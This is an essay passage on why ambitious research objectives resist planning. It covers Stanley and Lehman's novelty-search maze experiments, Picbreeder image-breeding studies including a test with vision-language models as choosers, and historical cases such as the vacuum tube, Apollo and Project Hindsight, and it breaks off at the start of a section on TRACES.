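# Ambitious and modest objectives in AI research, and why breakthroughs are hard to forecast

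## Modest and ambitious objectives, and what counts as a breakthrough

Most organised research has an objective, a result chosen in advance and used to measure progress, such as a score on a test for AI systems, a cheaper battery, a landing on the Moon, or a machine that can do any intellectual work a person can. For some objectives, researchers already know the remaining steps or can find each next one by checking whether their measurements improve. For others, at least one step is missing that nobody can identify, and it may come from a field with no visible connection to the goal. Anyone who funds research, draws up a roadmap (a plan that lists intermediate results in order) or predicts when a technology will arrive has to guess which kind of objective they are dealing with.

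In their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015), the AI researchers Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argue that this difference should be taken seriously. Lehman studied under Stanley at the University of Central Florida, and they later worked together at Uber and OpenAI. Both now work at Lila Sciences, a company trying to automate laboratory science (*What's a Science Startup Doing with an Open-Endedness Team?*, 2026). Stanley leads its work on open-endedness, meaning searches that keep producing interesting results with no fixed end point. They came to their view through search algorithms, programs that look for solutions by generating many candidates and keeping some.

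### Research as search

They picture research as a room that holds every possible thing of some type. In a room of images, nearly everything is television static, and the paintings worth looking at are few and far apart. Inventions and theories have rooms of their own. People build new results out of the ones they already have, so nobody can walk straight to a chosen spot. For example, the Wright brothers needed an engine, and the people who invented the engine were not thinking about aeroplanes.

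A stepping stone is an earlier result without which people could not have reached a later one, as the engine was for the aeroplane. In *Questioning Objectives*, the opening chapter of their book, Stanley and Lehman (2015) write that the stepping stones to great discoveries often appear unrelated to what they make possible. Elsewhere in the book, they compare the searcher to someone crossing a lake in thick mist who can see only the stones near the shore.

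An objective is modest if the remaining steps are already known, or can be found one at a time by following some measure of progress. An ambitious objective requires at least one unknown step that the available measures do not point to. Stanley and Lehman instead say that the solutions to ambitious problems lie more than one stepping stone away. That seems slightly off, because distance is only a rough stand-in for how much a planner knows. A goal can be a dozen steps away with every step known, or one step away with nobody knowing what that step is.

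### The vacuum tube

The book's main historical example is the computer. In 1837 Charles Babbage designed the analytical engine, a machine that could in theory carry out any computation. He never built it, partly because he had trouble making parts that were precise enough. Hooker (2020) recounts this in *The Hardware Lottery*, an essay on how the available machinery determines which research ideas succeed.

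Suppose a government of the 1840s had wanted to finish the job and hired a planner with a large budget. The planner would sensibly have funded better lathes, harder alloys and more accurate gears, and could have measured progress on each. The planner would not have funded work on vacuum tubes, because physicists had not yet discovered the electron and radio did not exist.

The vacuum tube came out of radio and electrical work. In 1904 the English physicist John Ambrose Fleming invented a tube that let current through in only one direction, to detect wireless telegraph signals. The American engineer Lee de Forest added a third electrode, a grid, and patented that version in 1908. A weak signal on the grid controlled a much stronger current, so the tube could amplify. In 1918 William Eccles and Frank Jordan described a circuit in which two amplifying tubes feed each other. That circuit became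 the basis of the flip-flop, which has two states and so can store one binary digit.

The tube then began to matter for computing because it switches in microseconds, while gears and relays take milliseconds. John Atanasoff and Clifford Berry demonstrated a prototype tube machine for solving linear equations in 1939. During the war, British codebreakers used the Colossus machines, which had 1,600 to 2,400 tubes each, against German teleprinter ciphers. The American ENIAC, completed in 1945, had over 17,000. Babbage had the right goal a century earlier, but that contributed surprisingly little to these machines. Hooker points out that when he died in 1871 no continuous path led from his ideas to them, and that later engineers had to rediscover several of those ideas.

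Stanley and Lehman overstate the point somewhat when they write, "If you think too much about computers you'll never think of vacuum tubes." Tubes were necessary for fast electronic machines but not for computing itself, since Konrad Zuse was building electromechanical binary computers in Germany in the same years. Once tube computers existed, manufacturers also made special high-reliability tubes for them, so computers played a considerable part in the tube's later history. Still, the people who took the early steps had other aims, and a planner guided only by the goal would have had no reason to fund those steps.

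A breakthrough is different from a discontinuity, though people tend to use the words interchangeably. A breakthrough is a result that depends on a step absent from the plans and methods of its time. A discontinuity is a jump well above the earlier trend of some measured quantity, whether or not a breakthrough caused it. ENIAC's operators at first programmed it with plugboards. Keeping the instructions in the same memory as the data was a breakthrough, but it did not make tubes switch any faster, so a chart of switching speed would show no discontinuity at that date.

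Breakthroughs can occur without a visible jump in a progress curve, and a jump may only mean that somebody applied a known technique at scale. Hooker cites a 2012 Google project that used 16,000 processor cores to classify pictures of cats. A year later, another group solved the same task with two cores and four graphics processing units (GPUs), chips developed for video games and film graphics. A chart of the hardware needed for the task would show a sharp drop, but other researchers had been running neural networks on GPUs since the mid-2000s.

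### Cost, difficulty and importance

By 1961 the American Moon programme was a modest objective in the sense used here, even though it was expensive, hard and important, which are the qualities people usually mean when they call a project "ambitious".

NASA's *Minutes of Meeting of Research Steering Committee on Manned Space Flight* (1959) list nine accomplishments in an order the committee thought sensible. The first is a man in space. An orbiting laboratory and a lunar reconnaissance satellite come before the Moon landing, which is seventh, and a landing on Mars or Venus is ninth. The members disagreed about whether their long-range objective should be the sixth item or the Moon landing. In February 1961 a working group under George Low, who ran the agency's crewed flight programme, gave NASA's leadership a full plan for the landing. The group wrote that "no invention or breakthrough is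 believed to be required" to make it feasible, and estimated the cost at about $7 billion over ten years.

A modest objective can involve many unknowns, as long as people know how to resolve them. Low's group warned that it would be misleading to imply that all the major problems were clear, and named two serious unknowns: the effect of long weightlessness on the crew and the best protection from radiation in space. A returning spacecraft would also enter the atmosphere at about one and a half times the speed of a satellite, with twice the kinetic energy, and nobody knew exactly how hot it would get. But the group could describe the work that would answer questions like these. Engineers would fly test vehicles at higher and higher speeds to learn about the heating. Satellites and probes already on the schedule would measure the radiation and examine the lunar surface before anyone had to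 build the final hardware.

The working group's cost estimate was much too low. By April 1961 NASA's new administrator, James Webb, was telling Congress to expect $20 billion to $40 billion over ten years, roughly three to six times the group's figure, according to *Chariots for Apollo*, the agency's history of the lunar spacecraft. The route also changed. In 1961 the planners were considering refuelling in Earth orbit or flying direct on a giant rocket, but the astronauts who landed in July 1969 did neither. They left their main craft in orbit around the Moon and went down in a small lander. This route rearranged pieces already on the planners' list (rendezvous between spacecraft, a separate landing module) and didn't require anyone to discover a new principle. A goal can therefore be modest even when its budget is wrong by a factor of several and the route is still undecided.

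An ambitious objective also need not be difficult, since the missing step may be very easy once somebody has noticed it. Engineers developed the magnetron, a tube that generates microwaves, for radar. According to Stanley and Lehman, the microwave oven became thinkable in 1946, when Percy Spencer noticed that a magnetron had melted the chocolate bar in his pocket. Mostly, people had lacked the idea that a radar part could heat food. Lehman sometimes uses "ambitious" in its everyday sense of unlikely to succeed, as when he told Lila Sciences that some of his team's projects are "highly ambitious" while others are more likely to succeed. But a project can be unlikely to succeed because it has a small budget or a short deadline, and more money or time will improve its chances. It is much less clear that they help when a project depends on an idea nobody has had.

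Stanley and Lehman call importance "just another broken objective compass". Their example from biology is a flatworm, an ancestor of humans that was not notable for its intelligence but contributed a body with two matching sides. Someone looking for early signs of the ability to write poetry would have passed it over. Unimportant goals can also be ambitious. On Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures by choosing among mutated copies, users who aimed at a particular kind of image were often frustrated, even though the results mattered little.

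### The label depends on the date

In *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994), a critique of an annual prize for programs that imitate human conversation, the computer scientist Stuart Shieber imagined a prize for human-powered flight, founded in 1492 and awarded each year to whoever gets highest. A clever man with big springs on his shoes wins the first contest. A year is too short to invent the airfoil, so everyone in the next contest builds bigger springs. Twenty-five years later, the head of the prize committee reports that there has been little progress and that everyone is still making springs.

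Height above the ground is a reasonable measure of flight, but the contestants in this story could keep improving it for decades without getting any closer to a wing. Researchers who study search algorithms call it deception when improving the measure of progress leads away from the goal or into a dead end.

In 1959 the industrialist Henry Kremer offered a real cash prize for a human-powered flight around a figure-of-eight course. By then engineers understood wings and could calculate how much lift a design would produce and how much power a cyclist would have to supply. The problem was still hard, and Paul MacCready's team didn't win until 1977, but contestants could tell a better aircraft from a worse one, and the better ones did lead to the prize. The goal had barely changed since Shieber's 1492, but it had gone from ambitious to modest because people had since worked out more of the necessary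 steps, mostly for other reasons.

The electronic computer went through the same change sometime between Babbage and ENIAC. By the 1940s, the remaining trouble had become a nuisance: tube failures that engineers could count and work to reduce. ENIAC lost a tube every two days on average, and finding the dead one took about 15 minutes.

Whether a goal is ambitious therefore depends on what people know at the time, so a classification from ten years ago may be out of date. The people working on the goal may be slow to notice the change, because the missing piece can come from a field they don't read.

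### The thesis, and the planner's problem

Stanley and Lehman argue that fixing an objective and steering by measured progress works well when the objective is "sufficiently modest", or only a stepping stone away. The method tends to fail when the objective is ambitious, because the stepping stones to an ambitious goal rarely resemble it. They conclude that making a great achievement an objective makes it less likely. They recommend collecting new and interesting results and building on them to find more, without deciding beforehand where they should lead.

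Lehman and Stanley (2011) gave an earlier, more technical version of this argument in *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*. They proposed that most ambitious objectives "do not illuminate a path to themselves", and that the more ambitious the objective, the less a searcher learns from an improving score. They supported this with novelty search, an algorithm that rewards behaviour unlike anything it has produced before and ignores distance to the goal.

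Part of the thesis is close to true by definition. If an ambitious objective is one that present measures do not point to, then steering by those measures will not find the missing step, except by luck. Two other parts are claims about the world and could be false. The first is that most goals worth caring about are ambitious. Stanley and Lehman take an extreme position here, writing that any problem without deception is trivial because its stepping stones would be obvious. The Moon landing is a fairly strong counterexample, since it took a government agency a decade of work. The second claim is that exploring without an objective does better. Here they are more careful than their title suggests, and admit that there is no way to say which treasures such a search will find. That makes it of little use to somebody who needs one particular result, such as a cure for one disease.

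That person also has to classify the goal before knowing how anyone will reach it. The definitions depend on whether a step is missing, and the best evidence of that is the completed route, which isn't available until the goal has been reached. Low's group had to decide in February 1961, eight years before the landing. They correctly judged that no breakthrough was necessary, though Low was not neutral, having argued for a lunar landing since at least 1959. Shieber's spring-makers could have wrongly made the same claim about their own goal and cited twenty-five years of rising scores in support. What evidence could a planner have used at the time to tell the two cases apart?

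## Experiments in which aiming at the goal kept a search from reaching it

A planner in the middle of a project cannot check whether a rising score is leading to the goal, but researchers can check this in a small artificial problem, where they know the goal's location and can repeat the search under a different rule. Stanley, Lehman and their colleagues have run such tests with simulated robots and computer-generated pictures. In their best-known experiment, a program that rewarded robots for getting closer to the goal almost never produced one that reached it. The same program nearly always succeeded when it ignored the goal and rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new.

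### A maze with a dead end near the goal

Suppose a robot has to cross a walled maze. The direct route leads to a dead end just short of the goal, while the open route takes the robot further away for a while. If a program scores each robot by how close it finishes to the goal, a robot stuck in the dead end scores higher than one halfway along the open route, so the program keeps the stuck robot and discards the other. This is called deception, and in a maze it is easy to see from above. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, compare it to a Chinese finger trap, in which you have to push your fingers together before you can pull them free.

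They built an easier and a harder maze of this kind. The robot had six sensors that measured the distance to the walls and four that showed the rough direction of the goal, and a small neural network turned the readings into steering and speed. The program searched for a network that could drive the robot to the goal, rather than for a path on a map. It used an evolutionary algorithm, which tested a population of networks, kept the ones with the best scores, and made new ones by randomly altering and combining them. The algorithm was NEAT, which Stanley had developed with Risto Miikkulainen. It starts with very small networks and adds nodes and connections over the generations.

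Lehman and Stanley define a deceptive problem loosely, as one where a reasonable evolutionary algorithm will not reach the objective in a reasonable time. By that definition nearly every hard problem is deceptive, so calling ambitious goals deceptive adds very little to calling them hard. It is more useful to call a problem deceptive only when better scores lead the search away from the objective, because an experimenter can check for that.

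### How novelty search works

Novelty search leaves the evolutionary machinery alone and changes only the score. It goes like this:

1. The researcher decides how to describe behaviour. In the maze, Lehman and Stanley used the robot's position when its time ran out.
2. The program runs every network in the current population and records the behaviour.
3. For each network, it finds the k most similar behaviours in the population and in an archive of past behaviours, and takes the average distance to them.
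4. If that average is above a set threshold, the behaviour goes into the archive.
5. The networks with the highest averages become the parents of the next generation, and the program returns to step 2.

The program also checks whether any robot has reached the goal, but only to decide when to stop.

The average in step 3 is the "sparseness" of a behaviour x:

ρ(x) = (1/k) × [dist(x, μ₁) + dist(x, μ₂) + … + dist(x, μₖ)]

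Here μ₁ is the nearest neighbour of x, μ₂ is the next nearest, and so on. The researcher chooses the distance measure, dist, and sets k by trial and error. Suppose k is 3. A robot that stops in a crowded dead end, with neighbours at distances of 1, 2 and 3, has a sparseness of 2. One that stops in an empty corridor, with neighbours at 10, 12 and 14, has a sparseness of 12, so it is much more likely to become a parent, even if it is further from the goal. After enough robots have stopped in that corridor, sparseness there falls and the search shifts to other places.

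Lehman and Stanley argue that novelty search need not be a slow, exhaustive search, because a vast number of different networks produce the same behaviour, such as driving into the same wall, so there are far fewer behaviours than networks. NEAT also tends to produce simple behaviours before complicated ones. In their example, a two-legged robot can at first only fall over. Novelty search rewards it for falling in new ways, but it soon runs out of them, and then it can only do something different by staying up for a while.

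Some critics object that novelty is just another objective. Lehman and Stanley answer that an objective describes where a search should go, while novelty depends on where the search has already been and so keeps changing. Their answer seems right if "objective" means a result fixed in advance.

### What happened in the mazes

Both methods succeeded in all 40 runs of the easier maze, but novelty search needed about 18,000 robot trials on average, while the goal-directed search needed about 56,000. In the harder maze, novelty search succeeded in 39 of 40 runs and the goal-directed search in 3 (a later passage of the paper gives 4).

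Lehman and Stanley also ran a control in which the program picked parents at random. It solved the harder maze in 4 of 40 runs, so selecting by distance to the goal did no better there than selecting at random. In the easier maze, random selection succeeded in only 21 of 40 runs, so selecting by distance clearly helped. Distance to the goal looks like an equally sensible score in both mazes, and a researcher could not have told from the score itself that it would fail to help in the harder one.

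The researchers then varied the set-up to find out what novelty search depends on. It still worked when they described each robot's behaviour in great detail, using 200 positions along its route. It also worked when they recorded only which of 16 squares the robot finished in, though it took about three times as long. It did much worse, with 11 successes in 40, when they recorded only the robot's distance from the goal. Robots in completely different parts of the maze can be the same distance from the goal, so a useful robot may not count as new if another has already reached a dead end at that distance.

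The most damaging change was removing two of the outer walls. The robot could then drive off into empty space, where it could keep reaching new stopping places without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search had apparently depended a good deal on the walls to keep the robot in the maze. Without them, it succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and the goal-directed search in 2 of 100, which is not a significant difference.

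### A walking robot and 360 random mazes

The walking experiment used a simulated two-legged robot that had 15 seconds to get as far as it could. Over 50 runs, the robots from novelty search travelled 4.04 metres on average, against 2.88 metres for those from a search that rewarded distance. The best robot from novelty search travelled 13.7 metres, and the best from the distance search travelled 6.8. Rewarding distance can favour a robot that lunges forward and falls, and more than 40% of the distance runs ended with gaits of fewer than four steps. In 80% of the novelty runs, the robot developed a repeating stride.

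The walking-robot experiment is weaker evidence than the harder maze, because the averages are not that far apart and the novelty runs varied a lot. Lehman and Stanley also chose to leave out the help that engineers usually give a walking robot, such as forcing its movements to be symmetrical or starting it on an easier task. An engineer who knows something about walking can often get around a bad score without giving up the objective. But this requires already knowing some of the steps toward the objective, so it is less useful for ambitious ones.

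A sceptic could also object that the researchers drew both mazes by hand to be deceptive. In *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley addressed this by using a program to generate 360 mazes with randomly placed walls. The shortest route through each maze was between 10 and 100 squares long, with four mazes for each length. This time they evolved short programs made of commands like "turn left" and "move forward", and ran each method ten times on every maze.

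Novelty search solved significantly more of the mazes than goal-directed search or random selection, so its advantage does not depend on a specially designed trap. But all three methods failed more often as the route got longer, and they reliably solved only a few mazes with routes longer than about 80. Lehman and Stanley concede that novelty search "too struggles to discover specific ambitious objectives from first principles".

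Giving up the objective improved the search at medium distances, but the search still failed at long ones. That result fits their pessimism about reaching particular distant goals by any method. It also suggests that the harder maze is weak evidence that ignoring a goal is a general way to reach it.

### Somebody has to say what counts as new

Novelty search doesn't use the location of the goal, but the researcher who sets it up usually knows it. *Agent Spaces* (2021), a theoretical paper, objects that the exploration, the diversity and the final reward all depend on the beliefs of the person who chose the description of behaviour. In the maze, the goal is a position, and Lehman and Stanley described behaviour by position. Meyerson and Miikkulainen (2017), in *Discovering Evolutionary Stepping Stones through Behavior Domination*, point out that researchers normally choose a description that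 fits the task. Lehman and Stanley could instead have recorded the direction the robot faced at the end, but that has much less to do with solving a maze, and a search for new final directions would presumably have produced many robots that spin on the spot.

Large behaviour spaces are a related problem for novelty search. Meyerson and Miikkulainen write that when many behaviours are possible, the search can become increasingly unfocused and spend most of its effort in regions that will never lead to anything. *Systematic Derivation of Behaviour Characterisations in Evolutionary Robotics* (2014) gives the same warning about spaces that are vast or include features unrelated to the task. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) says that the search "becomes lost" in unrestricted domains.

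Most people who work on these algorithms have since brought part of the objective back. The simplest mixture adds a score for novelty to a score for progress. Another method, MAP-Elites, divides the space of behaviours into bins and keeps the best performer in each, so a poor but unusual candidate doesn't have to compete with a good ordinary one. Lehman and Stanley suggest using novelty to find a rough solution and an objective to refine it. They also report that when Jean-Baptiste Mouret repeated the maze experiment, novelty alone found solutions fastest, but a combination found more exact ones. Meyerson and Miikkulainen take the spread of such mixtures as a strong sign that novelty alone is generally not enough for complex problems.

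*Particle Swarm Optimization based on Novelty Search* (Misra and Ray, 2022) summarises theoretical work by Doncieux and colleagues as showing that novelty search in the long run behaves like uniform random search over behaviours. This differs from picking networks at random, because most of those networks would do much the same thing. If you could pick behaviours at random, the far corner of the maze would come up as often as the starting point. *A Substrate-Independent Framework to Characterise Reservoir Computers* (2018) compared novelty search with random sampling of configurations in reservoir computers, which process signals using the dynamics of a fixed network or material. With the same number of trials, novelty search reached more of the behaviour space and covered it more evenly.

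If the comparison with random search is roughly right, it also explains the maze results. When the goal takes up a thousandth of all possible behaviours, a uniform sampler will hit it about once in a thousand tries, however deceptive the route is. Without the maze's outer walls, the goal's share shrinks towards zero. Novelty search would therefore be a good choice when somebody can define a fairly small space that contains the goal, but for many ambitious goals outside a simulation, nobody knows how to do that.

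### Breeding the skull a second time

Nobody had to define novelty in advance on Picbreeder, because users chose which pictures to breed. A user saw 15 pictures and picked one or more as parents, and the site used a version of NEAT to produce the next 15. Each picture came from a small network that took a point's coordinates and its distance from the centre, and returned the brightness or colour at that point. The networks combined functions such as sine waves, which give repetition, and bell curves, which give symmetry. Users could publish a picture for others to continue breeding from.

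The site as a whole had no target, but users found faces, cars and butterflies. One of its best-known pictures is a skull, which appeared after 74 generations. The skull's ancestors included shapes like a crescent, a doughnut and a dish. Users chose these shapes because they liked them, not because they were trying to get to a skull.

Woolley and Stanley (2011), in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation*, tested whether the same algorithm could rediscover pictures that users had bred if it was given them as targets. They chose six pictures and replaced the users' selections with a score for how closely each candidate matched the target, point by point. They increased the population from 15 to 150 and ran the algorithm 20 times per picture, for up to 30,000 generations per run.

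| Target picture | Generations on Picbreeder | Successful runs out of 20 | Average generations when successful | Connections in the original network | Average connections in the new networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple pattern | 1 | 14 | 3,774 | 5 | 23.4 |
| Crescent | 12 | 11 | 3,500 | 7 | 26.4 |
| Eye | 12 | 1 | 4,840 | 16 | 24 |
| Warp | 5 | 0 | – | 12 | – |
| Butterfly | 90 | 0 | – | 75 | – |
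| Skull | 74 | 0 | – | 57 | – |

The algorithm had already drawn a skull, so Woolley and Stanley attribute its failure to the target. The early ancestors of the eye look nothing like an eye, so a search that scores images by resemblance discards them. The researchers add that a more accurate score would make things worse, because it would penalize those ancestors more heavily.

### Whether that was a fair test

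The algorithm had to produce one particular picture, which the researchers had chosen after users found it, whereas the users only had to find something they liked. If the skull had never turned up, some other picture would have become famous instead. The algorithm's failure to reproduce the skull is therefore not very surprising.

Woolley and Stanley acknowledge that a person who tried to re-breed the skull from scratch would find it virtually impossible, and that nature has never produced the same organism twice in separate lineages. They conclude that researchers should stop judging these algorithms by whether they can repeat a result. That may well be correct, but it doesn't show that the target caused the failure. To show that, they would need to run the algorithm without a target and see whether it found the skull more often. The study has no such control, and I would be surprised if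 an untargeted run ever found it.

 The maze experiment is better in this respect, because both methods had to reach the same spot.

The figure of 74 generations also makes the users look more efficient than they were. It counts only the generations that led to the skull, about 1,100 pictures at 15 per generation, and leaves out all the breeding that led elsewhere. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (Earle, Arulkumaran and colleagues, 2026) uses a record of 9,758 pictures that users published between 2008 and about 2016, and puts the average session at 22 generations. That makes very roughly 3.2 million pictures across the site, while a single automated run could score up to 4.5 million. So the algorithm had more attempts than the users, but far fewer than the 4,000 times as many implied by the 74 generations.

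The easy pictures are better evidence that the target did some harm. The algorithm found the simple pattern in 14 of 20 runs, so bad luck alone cannot explain the result. But it took thousands of generations to find a picture that had first appeared in generation 1, and its networks had more than four times as many connections as the original. When Woolley and Stanley separately supplied the correct wiring and left only five connection strengths to adjust, 19 of 20 runs succeeded. Their explanation is that a search for resemblance matches the picture one piece at a time and adds a bit of network for each piece.

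### Another method reaches the skull

Woolley and Stanley wrote that "no image comparison, no matter how good, can really reward stepping stone images". Fourteen years later, Kumar, Clune and colleagues, including Stanley and Lehman, showed in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) that a search can reach the skull without those stepping stones. They used gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks. Evolution makes random changes and keeps the ones that score well, whereas gradient descent calculates how a small change in each connection would affect the error and adjusts all the connections together to reduce it.

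Researchers trained networks for 100,000 steps to match images of the skull, a butterfly and an apple point by point, again scoring them only on resemblance to the target. The networks reproduced all three, and the skull looks identical to the original.

The type of network also affected whether the search succeeded. When Kumar and colleagues kept the sparse, irregular wiring that had evolved on Picbreeder and started from random connection strengths, all three attempts at the skull got stuck. Gradient descent worked after they converted the wiring into a regular layered network with many more connections. Deriving the layers from the evolved skull may have supplied part of the solution, but it was probably not essential, since they report the same outcome for standard networks built only from ReLUs, a very common type of unit.

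The 2011 search failed to reach the skull with one method and one kind of network, but another combination could reach it, even though both used resemblance as their guide. Deception therefore depends on the search method as well as on the goal and the score. An ambitious objective can become modest when somebody invents a better search method, even if nobody has found the doughnut or the dish.

Kumar and colleagues are more interested in the networks' internal structure. In the Picbreeder skull, left-right symmetry appears early in the network and the later layers build on it. Changing a single connection can open the mouth or close one eye while the picture remains a skull. In the trained copy, the two sides form a symmetrical pattern only in the final layer, and changing a connection usually distorts the picture in a meaningless way. They call the copy's structure a "fractured entangled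 representation". It is fractured because the network handles one idea in several disconnected pieces, and entangled because things that ought to be separate affect each other.

They suspect that large language models have the same problem, and that it makes them worse at learning and at producing new ideas. In one of their examples, GPT-3 could add up pencils, pens and erasers but got the answer wrong for chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 no longer made that mistake, but they say it is unclear whether the underlying mechanism had improved or the model had just seen more cases. They offer this as a hypothesis, and generalizing from three small pictures to a language model is a very large step.

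It is also uncertain whether the target causes the tangle, because the networks differ in how they were trained as well as in whether they had a target. Kumar and colleagues point to the bloated networks from 2011, which NEAT produced with a target, as a sign that the target matters more than the algorithm. But aiming at a target evidently doesn't always produce a tangle, since *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions, though only within a narrow range of network depths and connection patterns.

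A weaker version of the original argument remains, which is that aiming directly at a result may produce it in a form that is hard to build on. That wouldn't matter to somebody who only wants a picture of a skull, but it could matter a lot to somebody who wants to breed the next picture from it.

### AI models in place of the users

If Picbreeder worked because it had no fixed target, something other than a person should be able to do the choosing. Earle and colleagues tested this by rebuilding the site and giving the users' role to vision-language models, AI systems that take in both pictures and text. They mostly used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

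In each session, the model looked at a sample of up to 100 published pictures and either chose one to breed from or started from scratch. It then picked parents from 15 pictures at a time for 20 generations and published one picture with a title. Ten copies of the model worked in parallel on a shared collection, and other copies rated the results. Each run had 2,000 sessions, and the researchers repeated every set-up six times. They compared the collections with one made by human users and with a baseline in which a program made every choice at random.

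The columns show how well each collection covered the names of 1,824 common objects, how varied its pictures looked, and how varied Gemini 2.5 Pro's captions of them were. Higher is better in each column.

| Who did the choosing | Coverage of object names | Visual variety | Variety of captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, standard set-up | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
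| The same, with 100 personalities | 0.089 | 0.659 | 0.710 |
| The same, with 1,000 personalities | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

In the standard set-up, the model was nearly as good as people at finding recognisable objects, but its collections were hardly more varied than random ones. It kept going back to the same few pictures and published dozens of slight variations on a fox or a fishbone. Replacing a quarter of its selection steps with random ones helped somewhat.

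Assigning personalities through short instructions, such as "You act like a joyful dancer moving to an unseen rhythm", helped more. With 1,000 personalities, the captions were about as varied as those for the human collection. However, 10–20% of the pictures in the collections with many personalities were noisy patterns that nobody could interpret. Earle and colleagues suspect that these work like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that are not there, so the high caption score probably overstates the collection's variety.

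The models also had an objective. Earle and colleagues describe them as agents without explicit objectives, but their instructions, printed in the paper's appendix, included the sentence "Your goal is to evolve images that resemble familiar real-world objects." That goal is much broader than one particular skull, but Picbreeder encouraged its users to follow whatever they found interesting. The instruction may have made the models more cautious. In one comparison, the human line of descent to a car went through a face, an eye and a frog, while the model's line went through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. Repeating the experiment without that sentence would be useful.

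The researchers also examined a skull-drawing network that one of the smaller Gemini models had bred. Changing its connections mostly produced other skulls, and the changes were smoother than in the copy that Kumar and colleagues had trained by gradient descent. However, no single connection opened the mouth or closed an eye. This somewhat supports the idea that breeding in small steps leads to tidier networks even when a machine chooses the images, but the evidence is only one skull, which is cruder than the original.

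A more capable model did not necessarily choose better. Gemini 3 Pro did worse than the older Gemini 2.5 Pro and often kept returning to mushrooms. The models had the same kind of breeding system as the human users and a shared collection to build on, but produced a duller set of pictures. Stanley and Lehman's advice to collect interesting results therefore depends on someone being good at recognising them, and none of these experiments tested whether scientists are.

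## Whether the argument carries over to human research

Stanley and Lehman take the lesson of the mazes and pictures a long way. They think the same failure occurs whenever an agency or a company funds research according to how directly it serves some distant goal. But a funding agency is not much like an evolutionary algorithm, so their experiments can only suggest this. Applied to people, the argument needs four premises:

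1. Ambitious goals need steps that nobody can yet name.
2. Those steps do not resemble the goal.
3. People who judge work by its closeness to the goal will therefore discard them.
4. People who follow what is interesting will keep them.

### The premises and the main objection to each

The first premise is true by definition here, so the dispute is over how many goals it covers. In *Review Essay*, the pseudonymous blogger kingcnut gives a current example, the search for something to replace the transformer, which is the network design behind today's language models.

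The main objection is that people, unlike a robot in a maze, can reason backwards from the goal, so they usually know something about an unknown step. In 1933 the physicist Leo Szilard worked out that a nuclear chain reaction would need an element that gives off more neutrons than it absorbs. He knew what he needed but looked in the wrong elements. Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found the fission of uranium in Berlin in December 1938, while studying what they took to be heavier elements. Reasoning backwards hadn't told Szilard where to look, but it let him recognise the missing step as soon as he heard of their discovery.

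The second premise depends on what "resemble" means. A doughnut scores badly against the Picbreeder skull when a program compares them point by point, but engineers compare things by what they do. Anyone planning a Moon landing can see that it needs a guidance system, as a guided missile does. Stanley and Lehman also use vacuum tubes and flatworms as examples because they are surprising, while people don't tell stories about a better drill that led to a slightly better engine. We therefore can't tell from such anecdotes how often the important steps come from unrelated work.

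The third premise holds for the maze program, which deletes a low-scoring network for good and never reconsiders its score. But people change their measures when they get stuck, and they publish results that missed the goal, so others can use them. The American Navaho missile never entered service, but it provided a lot of technology for later weapons. Still, a group of experts can behave rather like the maze program. In a sample of important scientific contributions to American weapons, investigators found that the researcher's peers had disagreed sharply about the approach that eventually worked. In each case the researcher left the group and found new funding. Those contributions might well have been lost if there had been only one funder, so the premise seems truer of one committee than of science as a whole.

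The fourth premise is the weakest. *A Review of “Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned”*, a post on the blog of the software company Atomic Object, objects that people have neither the time nor the resources to try every stepping stone. Novelty search avoids this problem in a maze because there are fairly few distinct behaviours to try, but nobody knows whether the same is true of research. Most interesting work presumably leads nowhere in particular. For the premise to guide a funder, following interest would have to produce more useful steps per dollar than directed work does, and a list of famous accidental discoveries doesn't show how many it produces.

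### Tracing weapons back to 1945

In the 1960s the US Department of Defense tried to measure whether its spending on research had paid off and what kind of research had been most useful. The resulting report, *Project HINDSIGHT* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), covered 20 systems, including missiles, torpedoes, sea mines, a radar, a howitzer and a transport aircraft.

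Teams of military and civilian engineers each compared one system with the older equipment it replaced. They looked for components that relied on science or technology the older equipment hadn't used. Then they asked the people who had used each new idea where they got it, went to that source, and repeated the question until they reached the originator. They counted "events", each a fairly short period of work in which somebody had an idea and first showed that it was feasible. They documented 710 events and estimated that a more exhaustive search would have found two or three times as many.

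They classed about 91% of the events as technology and 9% as science. Nearly all the science was research on an assigned problem. Only two events, or 0.3%, came from undirected basic research, which scientists do to extend knowledge with no application in view. In 61% of all events, the objective was to meet the requirements of a specific system, and over 85% of the technology events came after a group working on applications had defined the problem.

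The sampling seems to have been reasonably robust. Two teams studied the Mark 46 torpedo separately, and one investigated almost 40% more events than the other. But its events included about 90% of the other team's, and the proportions by funder, type of laboratory and cost were essentially the same.

Hindsight appears to count against the second premise, because most of the steps came from people who knew they were working on the problem. It also shows that planners misjudged what was already known. In at least three cases (the Bullpup and Lance missiles and the C-141 transport aircraft), development began after somebody gave an assurance that the necessary knowledge was in hand, but the dates of the events show that it wasn't. About 41% of the events behind Lance happened after development had started. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed this to designers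 who extrapolated too optimistically from experience. The engineers still found what they needed by working on the problem, so misjudging which steps were known did not make these goals ambitious.

Some of the most valuable science fits neither side very well. Four groups of events mattered to many systems: information and filter theory, inertial guidance, rocket engines and propellants, and transistors. Most of that research was independent of any particular weapon, but the people guiding it were acutely aware of the problems design engineers faced. They weren't simply following their curiosity, but they also didn't judge their work by how close it was to a finished missile.

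### Tracing inventions back to the 1850s

Project Hindsight annoyed people who depended on money for basic research. The National Science Foundation, which provides much of that money, commissioned a reply, *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968). It examined five innovations: the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope, the video tape recorder, magnetic ferrites, and matrix isolation, a technique for trapping reactive molecules in a frozen solid for study.

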